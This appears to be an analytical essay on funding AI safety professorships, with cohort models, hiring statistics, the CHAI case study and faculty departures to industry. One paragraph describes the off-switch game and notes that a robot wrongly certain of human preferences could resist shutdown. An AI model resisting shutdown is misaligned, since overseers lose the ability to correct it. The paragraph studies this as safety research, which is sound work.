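In the first ten years, students do about 96% of the work. Interns, undergraduates, postdocs and the professor's own research would add to the early total. So a professorship produces research during the eight years it takes to train its first graduate.

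A year of a student's work is usually worth less than a year of a graduate's, especially at the start, when the student is taking courses and learning how to choose a problem. If it is worth half as much, students still account for more than 90% of the value in the first decade. The graduates' total matches the students' in year 22.

Once the lab is full, its students add nine years of work every year, and that number doesn't rise unless the professor raises more money. The number of graduates working in safety keeps growing. By the end of year 19 it reaches nine, equal to the number of students in the lab, and it rises by another 0.75 a year at no further cost to the donor. This later part of the return depends on the professor having a long career, whereas a sitting professor with the same budget could produce the early part and start sooner.

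The students' work may deserve a further discount. The essay's author thinks that most academic papers have no real-world effect, and that academics often don't know which problems are urgent because they don't work where the most advanced systems are built. Doctoral students also lack computing power and often can't access the inner workings of the best models. In a reply to a reader, the author called the shortage of computing power a "medium-sized deal". Students can show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with more resources then has to try it on a large one. This limitation has less effect on interpretability, building benchmarks and testing models for weaknesses.

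That is one person's experience of one doctoral programme, and the author presents it as "somewhat hot takes". Another reader replied that a doctoral programme was the easiest source of research funding for people without a PhD. The author also says PhDs build research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, because students can try their own ideas and see them fail. This suggests that some of the months a student spends on failed ideas may be the most useful part of the training.

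### When graduates become professors

The professor's output accumulates each year, but it compounds only if some of the graduates train students of their own. Let *f* be the share of the graduates staying in safety who become professors with PhD students.

Roughly 12% to 16% of computer science PhD graduates become professors, according to two estimates. The higher estimate adds the 9% who go straight into tenure-track jobs to a third of the 21.6% who take postdocs, although the one-third success rate comes from other sciences. Roy and colleagues divided the number of available posts by the number of graduates and got 12% to 13% for 2018 to 2021. Both estimates may include jobs at teaching colleges, where a professor may have no PhD students.

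With *f* at 15% and *s* at 50%, the average number of new safety professors the professor has trained reaches one in year 16 and 1.5 by the end of year 20. A professor who started in year 16 would see their first PhD student graduate in year 22 at the earliest. It takes about fourteen years to add each generation to the chain of professors that many donors imagine a professorship starting.

The academic reproduction number is the average number of new professors that one professor trains over a career. Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, adapted it from the basic reproduction number in epidemiology, *R*₀, which is the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. They found that an engineering professor in the United States graduates 7.8 PhDs over a career. If the number of posts stays the same, only one of the 7.8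 can take over the professor's job, so 12.8% of graduates can get an academic post.

The 7.8 is therefore a count of PhD graduates. It would be the number of new professors only if every graduate got a professorship, just as a disease spreads at its full rate only while everyone can still catch it. Once all the professorships are filled, each professor is replaced by one new professor on average, so the actual reproduction number is one.

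Suppose there are *P* posts and each professor stays for *C* years, so *P*/*C* posts fall vacant each year. If each professor graduates *g* students a year, *gP* graduates compete for those vacancies, and each has a 1/(*gC*) chance of getting one. A professor trains *gC* students over a career, so on average exactly one of them becomes a professor, however large *g* is. Training more students increases competition for posts without increasing the number of professors.

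The reproduction number can stay above one only while posts are growing. In the simulation from *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors* (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018), openings come from departures and new posts. If posts grow by a share *h* each year and a career lasts *C* years, the reproduction number is 1 + *hC*, so 2% growth and a twenty-year career would give 1.4. Computing departments can't count on 2% growth. In the departments that CRA tracks, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025, associate professors by 1.1% and full professors by 5.4%. The departments surveyed do expect to hire again next year, with planned hires equal to about 11.5% of their assistant professors.

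Roy and colleagues repeated the engineering calculation for 2006 to 2021, assuming a twenty-year career, and found an average of 8.1 PhDs per professor. A graduate's chance of a tenure-track post fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014, then settled between 11.3% and 12%. Computer science is close to the engineering average, at about eight PhDs per professor. At the median CRA programme's rate of 0.45 PhDs a year, a professor would produce nine in twenty years.

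AI safety can still grow inside a computer science faculty of fixed size, because departments can hire safety researchers for posts that would otherwise have gone to people in other subjects. Over a career of *C* years, a safety professor trains *m* × *C* × *s* × *f* new safety professors. With 1.5 students a year and a twenty-year career, that is 2.25, so their number would grow. With the median programme's 0.45 students a year, it is 0.68, and safety professors would gradually disappear unless donors kept paying for more or people moved in from other subjects. A professor has to graduate about two students every three years to be replaced by one safety professor.

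Even growth by a factor of 2.25 per generation could not last. One professor would have more than 3,000 professional descendants in the tenth generation, and academics in other subjects would object long before then. But ten generations at fourteen years each would take 140 years, so donors have more pressing problems than this limit.

The donor's choice of university has a large effect on *f*. Roy and colleagues cite a study which found that nearly 80% of the tenure-track professors hired from 2011 to 2020 had trained at 20% of American universities. A professor at one of those universities has a good chance of training other professors, but at most of the rest, even a good teacher's students will probably not go on to train researchers of their own.

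The post may still be a good investment. A writer for Discover objected that the reproduction-number approach assumes every PhD graduate wants to become a professor. Many don't, so a healthy field should produce more than one PhD per professor, and nobody can say how many is too many without knowing how many graduates don't want to become professors. Undark (2025) quotes Larremore, one of the researchers behind the hiring study, as saying that universities are "absolutely" overproducing PhDs for the number of academic jobs but probably not for the economy in general.

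Computing has already moved in this direction. In 2004, 206 of 391 new computer and information science PhDs with jobs lined up were going into academic jobs, excluding postdocs, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. In 2024, it was 378 of 1,372. The number rose by more than 80%, but the share fell from 53% to 28%. A donor who wants more safety researchers can also count graduates who take nonacademic jobs, provided they work on safety. The reproduction number matters mainly to a donor who wants universities to keep training safety researchers after the gift runs out.

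### How much the teachers matter

None of these calculations account for who trains the students. If able students would do equally well in any department, a donor could pay for scholarships instead of professors. Comparing the graduates of good and bad departments doesn't show how much the department matters, because the best students usually choose the best departments.

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, got around this problem by studying the dismissal of professors in Nazi Germany. In April 1933 the government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934, 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors (18.3%) had lost their posts. Those 41 had produced 46.8% of the profession's publications, weighted by citations.

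Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin lost 5 of its 13, while many departments lost nobody. Most of the dismissed professors soon left the country, so they could hardly keep supervising their students unofficially, and universities took years to fill most of the vacancies. Students in some departments therefore lost many of their best teachers for reasons unrelated to the students' ability.

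Waldinger followed 690 people who received mathematics PhDs from German universities between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger measured a department's quality in a given year by averaging the citation-weighted publications, from 1925 to 1932, of the professors present that year. The analysis compared the change in students' outcomes at departments that lost professors with the change elsewhere, controlling for permanent differences between departments, conditions that affected every student graduating in a given year, and the number of students per professor. It used only the changes in quality caused by the government's dismissal of professors. Quality rose in some departments because the dismissed professors had been less productive than average.

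Waldinger reports large effects when the average quality of the faculty rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much departments differ. The table shows each effect next to the average for all students in the sample.

| Student outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24.1% | +13 percentage points |
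| Became a full professor | 18.7% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 29.9% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

The method works only if the two groups of departments were following the same trend before 1933, and Waldinger reports several checks that support this. Jewish students were also persecuted, and the effect on their careers might have distorted the comparison, but excluding them did not change the results.

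Waldinger's study is good evidence that teachers affect students' careers, which makes it more plausible that a strong professor raises the quality of graduates as well as their number. It is less direct evidence about a single supervisor, because Waldinger measured the average quality of a department, and German mathematics departments had about seven professors each. Adding one excellent professor to a modern computer science department of fifty would barely change its average, though that professor could matter a great deal to the students they work with every week.

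Mathematics also had settled standards, so citations were a reasonable guide to good work. A safety professor's students could publish widely and become professors themselves while working on problems that do little to keep AI under control. Waldinger's result gives a donor a reason to look for an excellent researcher, but it doesn't help the donor identify which researchers have good judgement about safety.

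In a companion paper, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger used the same dismissals to study the scientists who kept their jobs. Their productivity depended on the quality of their co-authors but not on the quality of their local colleagues. If the same is true in computer science, a new safety professor is unlikely to improve the work of others in the department unless they write papers together.

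## The Center for Human-Compatible AI from 2016 to 2026

Donors can compare the timeline for a new professorship with ten years of results from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). The computer scientist Stuart Russell launched CHAI at UC Berkeley in 2016 with money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Russell had been on the Berkeley faculty since the 1980s and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The seven professors who joined him at the start, from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, also had posts. CHAI is therefore a test of funding a centre for existing professors, and a donor who creates a new post should expect slower results.

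CHAI's founding idea was that a machine should be unsure what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Its off-switch game, published in 2017, shows why that might help. Suppose a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person but doesn't know *U*. Acting at once is worth E[*U*] on average, and switching itself off is worth zero. If the robot waits, and the person knows *U* and allows the action only when *U* is positive, the result is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than either alternative. So the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Russell (2020), in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, concedes that this is a partial solution, since a robot that is wrongly certain about what people want could still resist being switched off. CHAI's students trained on problems like this one, though many now work on large language models.

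### The grants

Open Philanthropy made three grants directly to Berkeley for CHAI.

| Date | Amount | Length | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Five years | Launching the centre |
| November 2019 | $200,000 | Two years | Research by graduate students and postdocs |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | Five years | Expanding research and student training |

The three grants total $17,710,796. The dates of the second and third grants come from Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). Open Philanthropy more than doubled its annual support, from an average of $1.11 million in the first grant to $2.39 million in the third.

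EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* gives a lower total for Open Philanthropy's grants, just over $17.1 million as of June 2022. Open Philanthropy changed the amount of the 2021 grant in April 2024, which probably explains the gap of about $600,000. The entry also lists nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a little over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy provided about 95% of the money from these three funders.

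Open Philanthropy also supported CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that hires people and buys services for university groups. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*, which reproduces the funder's description, records a grant of $705,000 over two years, part of it for machine-learning researchers BERI employed. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* lists a later grant of $1,050,000 for interns' stipends, software and computing. These two grants bring the total to nearly $19.5 million, and Open Philanthropy made other grants to BERI for this work.

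The 2021 grant was due to run out around January 2026, and it is unclear what has replaced it. The later traceable grants are much smaller and narrower. One is the money for interns, and another is $775,000 for the lab of Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding professors, rather than for the centre. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* dates the Dragan grant to February 2025. Neither grant would cover the $2.39 million a year CHAI had been receiving. Coefficient Giving may have renewed the 2021 grant without much publicity, or CHAI may have spent it more slowly than planned.

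CHAI stayed open after the five years ended. In 2026 it was advertising for research scientists, and it invited about 250 people to the *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 4 to 7 June.

### The reasons and the forecast

Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for the 2016 grant. A centre would make it much easier for researchers curious about AI safety to learn about it and perhaps switch to it. It would also let people already committed to the subject spend more time on it and do better work. Finally, a well-funded centre at a major university would help establish AI safety within machine learning. Open Philanthropy also thought that new academic centres were a common part of successful attempts to build fields, and that Russell cared more about the risks of AI than any other mainstream academic of similar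 seniority it knew of.

There is decent evidence for the first reason. CHAI's yearly workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it was online, and to over 200 in 2023. Russell adds that a little over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop led them to significantly change their work. That share is impressive, but CHAI had picked the participants from past attendees' recommendations, and people tend to overrate an event's usefulness when its hosts ask. Better evidence is that Berkeley's AI admissions committee saw more and more applicants mention CHAI, although the committee included several CHAI professors.

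It is harder to say whether people already committed to safety got more done. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, counts 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021, and Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, counts 32 by student researchers in the following reporting year. Not all of CHAI's output is about AI safety; the 2023 publication list includes a paper on diagnosing hepatitis B. Russell gave hundreds of talks and interviews that year and met officials from several governments. This may well have been a good use of his time, but it left him less time for students.

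On the third reason, CHAI deliberately sent its papers to the most selective general AI conferences instead of to safety workshops. Its best evidence that the subject gained acceptance is that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a student of Russell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, became an assistant professor at MIT after giving a job talk on the risks of misaligned AI. Russell believed this was a first for a major university. CHAI isn't solely responsible for the subject's standing today, because ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made many more people take it seriously.

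Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's technical advisers would consider CHAI's reputation reasonably good.

The part of the prediction about CHAI's reputation almost certainly came true. By August 2018 its members had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. Open Philanthropy later doubled its support, which it would have been very unlikely to do if its advisers thought poorly of the group.

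The spending half is uncertain, because CHAI's progress reports cover papers, people and talks but not yearly budgets. The 2016 grant provided $1.11 million a year. Russell also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Even if he spent all the Future of Life Institute and DARPA money within two years, the total would have been about $1.57 million a year, and CHAI would have needed another $430,000 a year to reach $2 million. BERI's help and the other professors' own grants could have supplied that, so whether CHAI reached $2 million may depend on whose spending counts as CHAI's.

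A centre could have passed this test without adding anyone to the field. The first of the three reasons was to get more people working on AI safety, but the forecast didn't include a number for that.

### Who passed through

CHAI's *Our People* lists 15 former PhD students among its alumni, along with where they went. A sixteenth, Scott Emmons, appears among the affiliates, and Russell's 2023 report names two more graduates, Andrea Bajcsy and Paria Rashidinejad, for a total of 18. The entries for two of the 18, Lawrence Chan and Daniel Filan, still describe unfinished PhDs.

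| Destination | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| University faculty | 4 | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Andrea Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon) |
| Safety nonprofits | 5 | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) |
| Large AI companies | 6 | Rohin Shah, Michael Dennis and Scott Emmons (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
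| Other companies | 2 | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |
| Postdoc | 1 | Paria Rashidinejad (Berkeley) |

CHAI doesn't update every entry on its page, so some of these people will have moved on. The page still lists one professor as about to leave for Princeton in July 2018.

The list gives a first check on the cohort model's guess that *s*, the share of a lab's graduates who go on to work on safety, is 50%. Nine of the 18 clearly do, which gives the guess some support. The nine are the five at nonprofits; Hadfield-Menell; Shah and Toyer, who joined safety teams at their companies; and Emmons, who works on alignment. Sadigh, Fisac and Bajcsy study how robots can act safely around people, and counting them would raise the share to two thirds. With only 18 people, two or three different career choices would change the share a lot, and CHAI may have lost touch with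 students who left the field.

Four of the 18, or 22%, became professors, compared with roughly 12% to 16% of computer science PhDs nationally. Universities like to hire from top departments such as Berkeley's, so a good lab elsewhere would probably place fewer graduates as professors.

The alumni also include three former postdocs and research fellows. Karthika Mohan became an assistant professor at Oregon State University, Erdem Bıyık became one at the University of Southern California, and Alex Turner joined Google DeepMind's scalable alignment team. All three had done their PhDs elsewhere, so CHAI contributed one to four years of their training.

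Interns are the largest group. CHAI lists 60 former interns, starting in 2017, which fits the figure of about seven a year in Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Most of their entries were written during the internship, so they don't include later careers. The few careers that can be traced suggest that an internship works as a long interview. Turner was an intern before he was a research fellow, and four of the 20 PhD students on CHAI's current list were interns first. Beth Barnes went from the first group of interns to OpenAI.

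The number of PhD students has not obviously grown since the larger grant began. CHAI had roughly 25 in September 2020 and now lists 20, though the earlier figure may include students at Michigan and Cornell. Five of the 20 started in 2020 and only one in 2025. Recruitment may have fallen even more than this, since older students have had more time to graduate and leave the list, unless CHAI has been slow to add newcomers. Dragan, who advised many of the earlier students, has gone to Google DeepMind. Some of the extra money evidently paid for people this count leaves out, as CHAI has also hired postdocs, a senior scientist who studies recommender systems and a policy fellow.

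### How long it took

The lag between funding and results looks short if judged by CHAI's best-known placements. CHAI announced three together, with Fisac starting at Princeton in the summer of 2020, Hadfield-Menell due at MIT in July 2021, and Shah going to DeepMind. (The 2022 progress report puts Fisac's start in July 2021, but the 2020 report, written in September 2020, says he had already begun.) CHAI later announced Mohan's move to Oregon State. All four had new jobs within about five years of the first grant.

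Three of them, however, were already at Berkeley when the grant arrived.

| Person | Arrived at Berkeley | Next post | Years from the 2016 grant | Years from arriving at Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac | 2013, as a PhD student | Princeton, 2020 | 4 | 7 |
| Hadfield-Menell | 2013, as a PhD student | MIT, 2021 | 5 | 8 |
| Shah | 2014, as a PhD student | DeepMind, after finishing in 2020 | 4 | 6 |
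| Mohan | 2017, as a postdoc | Oregon State, 2021 | 5 | 4 |

Fisac became interested in CHAI's subject through a course on human-compatible AI that Russell and Dragan taught in spring 2016, several months before Open Philanthropy made the grant. Hadfield-Menell was the first author of the 2016 paper that introduced CHAI's central model. The grant may have helped both of them finish their PhDs and find good jobs, but it did not bring them to Berkeley or to the subject.

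Shah's case is better evidence for the grant. He spent his first years at Berkeley on program synthesis, getting computers to write programs, and joined CHAI in autumn 2017. He was already convinced that AI safety mattered, so CHAI did not persuade him of that, but it gave him a group of advisers and fellow students at the university where he was enrolled. Without it, he might have had to finish a thesis on another topic or leave. Three years after joining CHAI, he was about to move to DeepMind.

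Of the 13 former PhD students whose dates CHAI gives, eight had started by autumn 2016 and had applied by the previous winter at the latest. The other five show how long it takes to train someone from the beginning.

| Student | Started | Left | Years from the 2016 grant to leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli | 2017 | 2022 | 6 |
| Hendrycks | 2018 | 2022 | 6 |
| Gleave | 2017 | 2023 | 7 |
| Toyer | 2018 | 2024 | 8 |
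| Watkins | 2019 | 2024 | 8 |

The average lag is seven years, the same as the cohort model's wait from year 1 to year 8, even though CHAI needed no faculty search. CHAI's average includes students who arrived two or three years after the grant but excludes anyone who started in those years and is still studying. The shortest lag was six years.

None of the five became a professor straight away. The three whose dates are available, Sadigh, Hadfield-Menell and Fisac, had all begun their PhDs by 2013, so it would be too generous to credit the CHAI grant with producing professors at Stanford, MIT and Princeton within five years.

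The lag can still be shorter if a donor funds a place where good students are already looking for something to work on, as happened with Shah. This is also a reason to choose a large department, where a safety professor can recruit from other labs as well as from each winter's applicants.

### The second generation

Fisac and Hadfield-Menell now train their own students. If Fisac's first students started in 2020 or 2021 and took the national median of 5.7 years, they would finish in 2026 or 2027. Hadfield-Menell's would finish a year later. Some students finish faster, but most PhDs from the two groups will come at least ten years after the 2016 grant, and any graduates who become professors will do so later still.

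In one case, a student became a professor and trained another professor more quickly. Sadigh finished her PhD at Berkeley in 2017 and became a professor at Stanford. Bıyık did his PhD with her there, graduated in 2022, spent a year at CHAI as a postdoc, and became a professor in 2023. Sadigh had begun her own PhD in 2012 and worked in the lab of Shankar Sastry, an electrical engineer, before a collaboration with Dragan connected her to CHAI. She was a student for at most one year after the grant. The case is evidence that a new generation of professors can appear within six years in a growing subject, but not that Open Philanthropy paid for it.

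Students also move between the groups. Julian Yocum worked with Hadfield-Menell as a student at MIT, was an intern at CHAI, and returned to Berkeley for a PhD in 2024. Stephen Casper went from an internship at CHAI to a PhD with Hadfield-Menell. This movement helps both groups find good people, but it makes their students difficult to count separately. If a donor credits CHAI with Hadfield-Menell's students and then credits it again when one of them arrives in Berkeley, the donor counts the same person twice.

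CHAI graduates who become professors also need funding for their research. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group* records a grant from Open Philanthropy, through BERI, to Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT, after earlier support in March 2024. MIT pays Hadfield-Menell, which is the saving donors hope for when a graduate gets a faculty job, but the original funder still helps pay for the group's research.

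By 2020, CHAI was in touch with established professors at other universities as well as those it had trained. Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, the Toronto professors who later received chairs from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, attended CHAI's workshop that year. They were part of a group preparing a proposal for a safety and governance institute costing $12 million to $24 million. CHAI didn't train them, and they might have turned to safety anyway, but encouraging an established professor could produce another lab many years sooner than training a new professor.

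### What each graduate cost

Dividing Open Philanthropy's $17.7 million by the 18 former students gives about $984,000 each. Counting only the nine who clearly work on safety raises the figure to just under $2 million. A donor could also include the 20 current students, since the grants have helped to train them too, which lowers the cost to $466,000 per student.

| People counted | Number | Cost each |
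|---|---|---|
| Former and current PhD students | 38 | $466,000 |
| Former PhD students | 18 | $984,000 |
| Former PhD students clearly working on safety | 9 | $1.97 million |

For comparison, a six-year PhD would cost $600,000 at the $100,000 a year assumed earlier. These figures are rough. They count all of Open Philanthropy's money as spending on PhD students, which overstates the cost because the money also paid for other people and activities. They also leave out Berkeley's payments to the professors, the professors' other research grants and the years that some students spent at Berkeley before 2016, which understates it.

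They also leave out what the students did before they graduated, as well as the interns, postdocs, workshops and courses. Russell's textbook reaches far more students than CHAI does. Almost 1,500 universities use the book, and its 2020 edition covers the risks of giving a machine a fixed objective. Russell would presumably have revised it even without CHAI, but much of the new material came from CHAI's papers.

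A graduate who starts an organisation can matter more than several who join one. Gleave founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and field-building. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it obtained more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, well above the total Open Philanthropy gave CHAI directly in ten years. That money can't simply be counted as a return on the CHAI grants, since Coefficient Giving was one of the main supporters and could have spent its share on other safety work. Gleave's contribution was to create an organisation for funders to support. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, so two of the five students who started after the grant went on to lead organisations, which an average cost per graduate doesn't show.

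### What would have happened anyway

Russell would almost certainly have worked on AI safety without Open Philanthropy. He had a permanent post, had already taught a course on the subject, and held grants for his and his students' research. But the Leverhulme money was only $150,000 a year, enough to support one or two students. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell had already committed most of his funds or soon would, and that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money. The 2016 grant was large enough to support about 11 PhD students at a time.

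Another funder might have supported CHAI instead. Russell had applied to the US National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, or $700,000 to $1 million a year, which would have replaced between 63% and 90% of Open Philanthropy's first grant. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait, because competition was strong and a decision was many months away. It knew of nobody else likely to provide much soon. CHAI's later reports describe private gifts as its main support, which suggests that the government money didn't arrive on that scale.

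So the grant probably created the centre. Its effect on each student is less certain, because good students had other options. Hendrycks published mainly with Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, two Berkeley professors whom CHAI lists as affiliates, and he might have had much the same career if CHAI had never existed. Watkins had one adviser from CHAI and another from outside it. The centre did more for Gleave and Toyer, who worked with Russell, though even they might have found another route into the field.

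Let *G* be the money, *N* the number of former students, *s* the share working on safety, and *a* the share of those who would not be doing so without the grants. The cost of each added safety researcher is

*G* / (*N* × *s* × *a*)

With *G* at $17.7 million, *N* at 18 and *s* at 50%, the cost is $2.6 million if *a* is three quarters, $3.9 million if it is a half, and $7.9 million if it is a quarter. Nobody has measured *a*, but a half seems more plausible than three quarters for this group, because most of the students with known dates had enrolled by autumn 2016. The cost should fall as the current students graduate, because they all started in 2019 or later, when CHAI was well known and applicants were asking for it by name.

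When Open Philanthropy funded CHAI, it backed a famous professor who had already decided to work on AI safety, at a university where strong students were already enrolled. This lowered the risk of failure and brought results sooner, but some of the good results were already likely before the grant. If a donor funded a new professorship for someone less established, that professor would need the money more but would have a harder time attracting students like Gleave.

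## When professors and graduates leave for companies

AI companies hire both the professors whom donors fund and the graduates whom those professors train. Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding professors, went to Google DeepMind, and a third of CHAI's former PhD students joined large AI companies. A lab stops admitting students when its professor leaves. If a graduate chooses a company over a university, the field may still gain a safety researcher but not a teacher.

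### What each departure costs

In the cohort model, a professor arrives in year 2 and admits 1.5 PhD students a year. If the professor stays, 34.5 students will have graduated by the end of year 30. If the professor leaves at the start of year 8, just before the first students finish, the lab will have admitted only nine, and they will need colleagues who are able and willing to take over as supervisors.

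Now suppose the professor stays, but companies hire more of the graduates. If company salaries reduced the share of safety graduates who become professors from the assumed 15% to 5%, the professor would train 0.75 new safety professors over twenty years instead of 2.25, and the number of safety professors would shrink with each generation. But the lab would still add about ten safety researchers by the end of year 20, because that count includes people who do safety work at companies.

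When graduates do safety work at a company instead of becoming professors, the only loss is the students they would have trained. Those students would have graduated at least 14 years after the gift, so a donor who expects transformative AI within ten years loses almost nothing.

This reasoning assumes that a safety job at a company is worth as much as one anywhere else. It could be worth more, because company researchers can work on the strongest models with far more computing power, or less, because the company might otherwise have hired someone equally good or keeps the results private. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a summary of research on 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, reports that those who moved permanently from academia to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year afterwards. The drop may be smaller on safety teams, some of which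 publish a lot.

BAIR (2026), Berkeley's AI research lab, listed 37 new PhDs, of whom 23 described what they would do next. Seventeen were going to work at or with companies, and three had postdocs or fellowships. Only two had faculty posts, and one of them was also joining Amazon.

Stuart Russell co-supervised two of the 37. Niklas Lauffer, who worked on AI safety, went to Google DeepMind, and Hanlin Zhu, who studied how language models reason, went to OpenAI. Neither move gives the safety field a teacher. The field still gains a researcher if Lauffer continues with safety, but it gains nobody from Zhu's move if Zhu works on making OpenAI's models more capable.

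### Pay, and how many professors leave

Universities can't compete with companies for the best-paid researchers. The Becker Friedman Institute describes research that links publication records to Census Bureau data on jobs and earnings. In industry, pay for the top 1% of AI researchers was $595,000 in 2001 and later rose to $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars. Top academic salaries rose only from $301,000 to $392,000, so top industry pay went from about twice top academic pay to about five times as much. By 2019, 68% of AI researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001.

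An ordinary move pays much less than this. Earnings rose by 63% for researchers who left academia for good, relative to similar people who changed jobs within it. For a professor earning $200,000, that would be another $126,000 a year, which a donor could match forever with an endowment of $2.5 million to $3.2 million. But donors are unlikely to endow a match for a $1.94 million salary, and a well-known safety professor is more likely than most to get such an offer.

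Companies also attract researchers with data and hardware that few universities can afford. Donors can reduce this advantage by buying computing time for a lab, without changing salaries.

Young researchers have driven the increase in moves to industry, mostly to large, established firms. A donor who funds a new assistant professor should therefore worry that the professor will leave for a company.

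For *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2022) searched LinkedIn for tenured and tenure-track AI professors at North American universities, partly using the names of reviewers for three large AI conferences. They found 211 who took a company job or founded an AI startup between 2004 and 2018. One left in 2004, and 40 left in each of 2017 and 2018. Google and DeepMind together hired 22 of the 211, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Carnegie Mellon lost 16 tenured professors.

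The professors who left also became more prominent. From 2005 to 2011, they accounted for around 5% of the citations of all AI professors at the universities they left. By 2018, their share was almost 19%.

The 84 universities in the main analysis had an average of seven AI professors each, or about 590 in total. Forty departures a year would mean a yearly risk of roughly 7%, and the average of 14 a year over the whole period would mean roughly 2.4%. The true rates could be lower, because AI faculties had grown by 2018 and some departures may have been from other universities. They could also be higher, because the LinkedIn search found only about 71% of the AI professors at four universities where Gofman and Jin checked. Of the 211 professors who left, 70 kept a university affiliation, so the rate of complete departures is about a third lower.

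Let *h* be the chance that a professor leaves in any given year, and *m* the number of students admitted each year. Over a career of up to *n* years, the expected number of students admitted is

*m* × (1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ) / *h*

A professor who admits 1.5 students a year for thirty years admits 45 in total. If the professor has a 2% chance of leaving each year, the expected total falls to 34, and with a 7% chance it falls to 19. A donor who assumes a thirty-year career could therefore overestimate the number of students by a factor of more than two.

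### The students left behind

Gofman and Jin also measured what happened to students at the universities that lost professors. Their sample was 504 people who graduated from the 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and went on to found AI startups. For each university and graduation year, they estimated

ln(1 + *E*) = year effect + university effect + *β* × *D* + *φ* × *R* + error

Here *E* is the number of that year's graduates who later founded an AI startup, *D* is the share of AI professors who had left in the preceding years, and *R* is the computer science department's rank. The university effect removes lasting advantages, such as being near Silicon Valley, and the year effect removes changes common to all universities. A negative *β* means a university produced fewer founders than usual after losing more professors than usual.

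Gofman and Jin found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the loss of tenured professors four to six years before students graduated was associated with nearly 5% fewer startup founders among those students. The founders' startups also raised 20% less early funding, a drop of $1.66 million. The effect on the number of founders was larger when the departing professors worked on deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) or came from a top-ten department. Losing untenured professors had no significant effect, nor did losing professors in the last three years before graduation, when students had already had some chance to learn from them.

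The five per cent effect is small in absolute terms. The average university produced two founders every three years, so it would lose about one every thirty years. Stanford, which produced 125 founders in the nine years of the sample, would lose two every three years.

Gofman and Jin think the students founded fewer companies because they had learned less about AI. Startups in other areas of information technology didn't suffer, which supports this explanation. The universities also continued to attract PhD students with prestigious AI fellowships, which suggests that applicants keep coming to a department after its best-known professor leaves.

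According to the paper, a departure does most harm when it happens before a student enrols. That fits undergraduates and master's students better than PhD students, who would usually have been in their first two years when the professor left. For a PhD student, the more likely harm is losing an adviser early on.

There are two problems with applying these results to AI safety. First, Gofman and Jin counted startups, so a student who joined a safety team instead of founding a company would appear as a loss. Second, the professors chose to leave, unlike the mathematicians in Waldinger's study, whom the Nazi government dismissed. Companies that wanted a university's AI expertise may have recruited both its professors and its graduates, leaving fewer people to found startups even if teaching had not suffered. Gofman and Jin reply that the effect was strongest at top universities, which companies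 already knew well. This is reasonable but not conclusive. Their study is some evidence that later students suffer when a senior professor leaves, but a donor can't use it to estimate how much safety research is lost.

### Seven professors and their groups

All seven safety professors in the table still hold university posts, which is more encouraging, at least on paper, than the pay figures.

| Professor | University post | Other main job | What happened to the group |
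|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bowman | New York University, on leave since 2022 | Anthropic | He stopped taking students; two colleagues help lead the group |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Google DeepMind | Her lab received a grant in February 2025 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Berkeley | Transluce, a nonprofit | He still runs it |
| Roger Grosse | Toronto | Anthropic | He holds both jobs |
| David Duvenaud | Toronto | None at a large AI company | He returned after 16 months at Anthropic |
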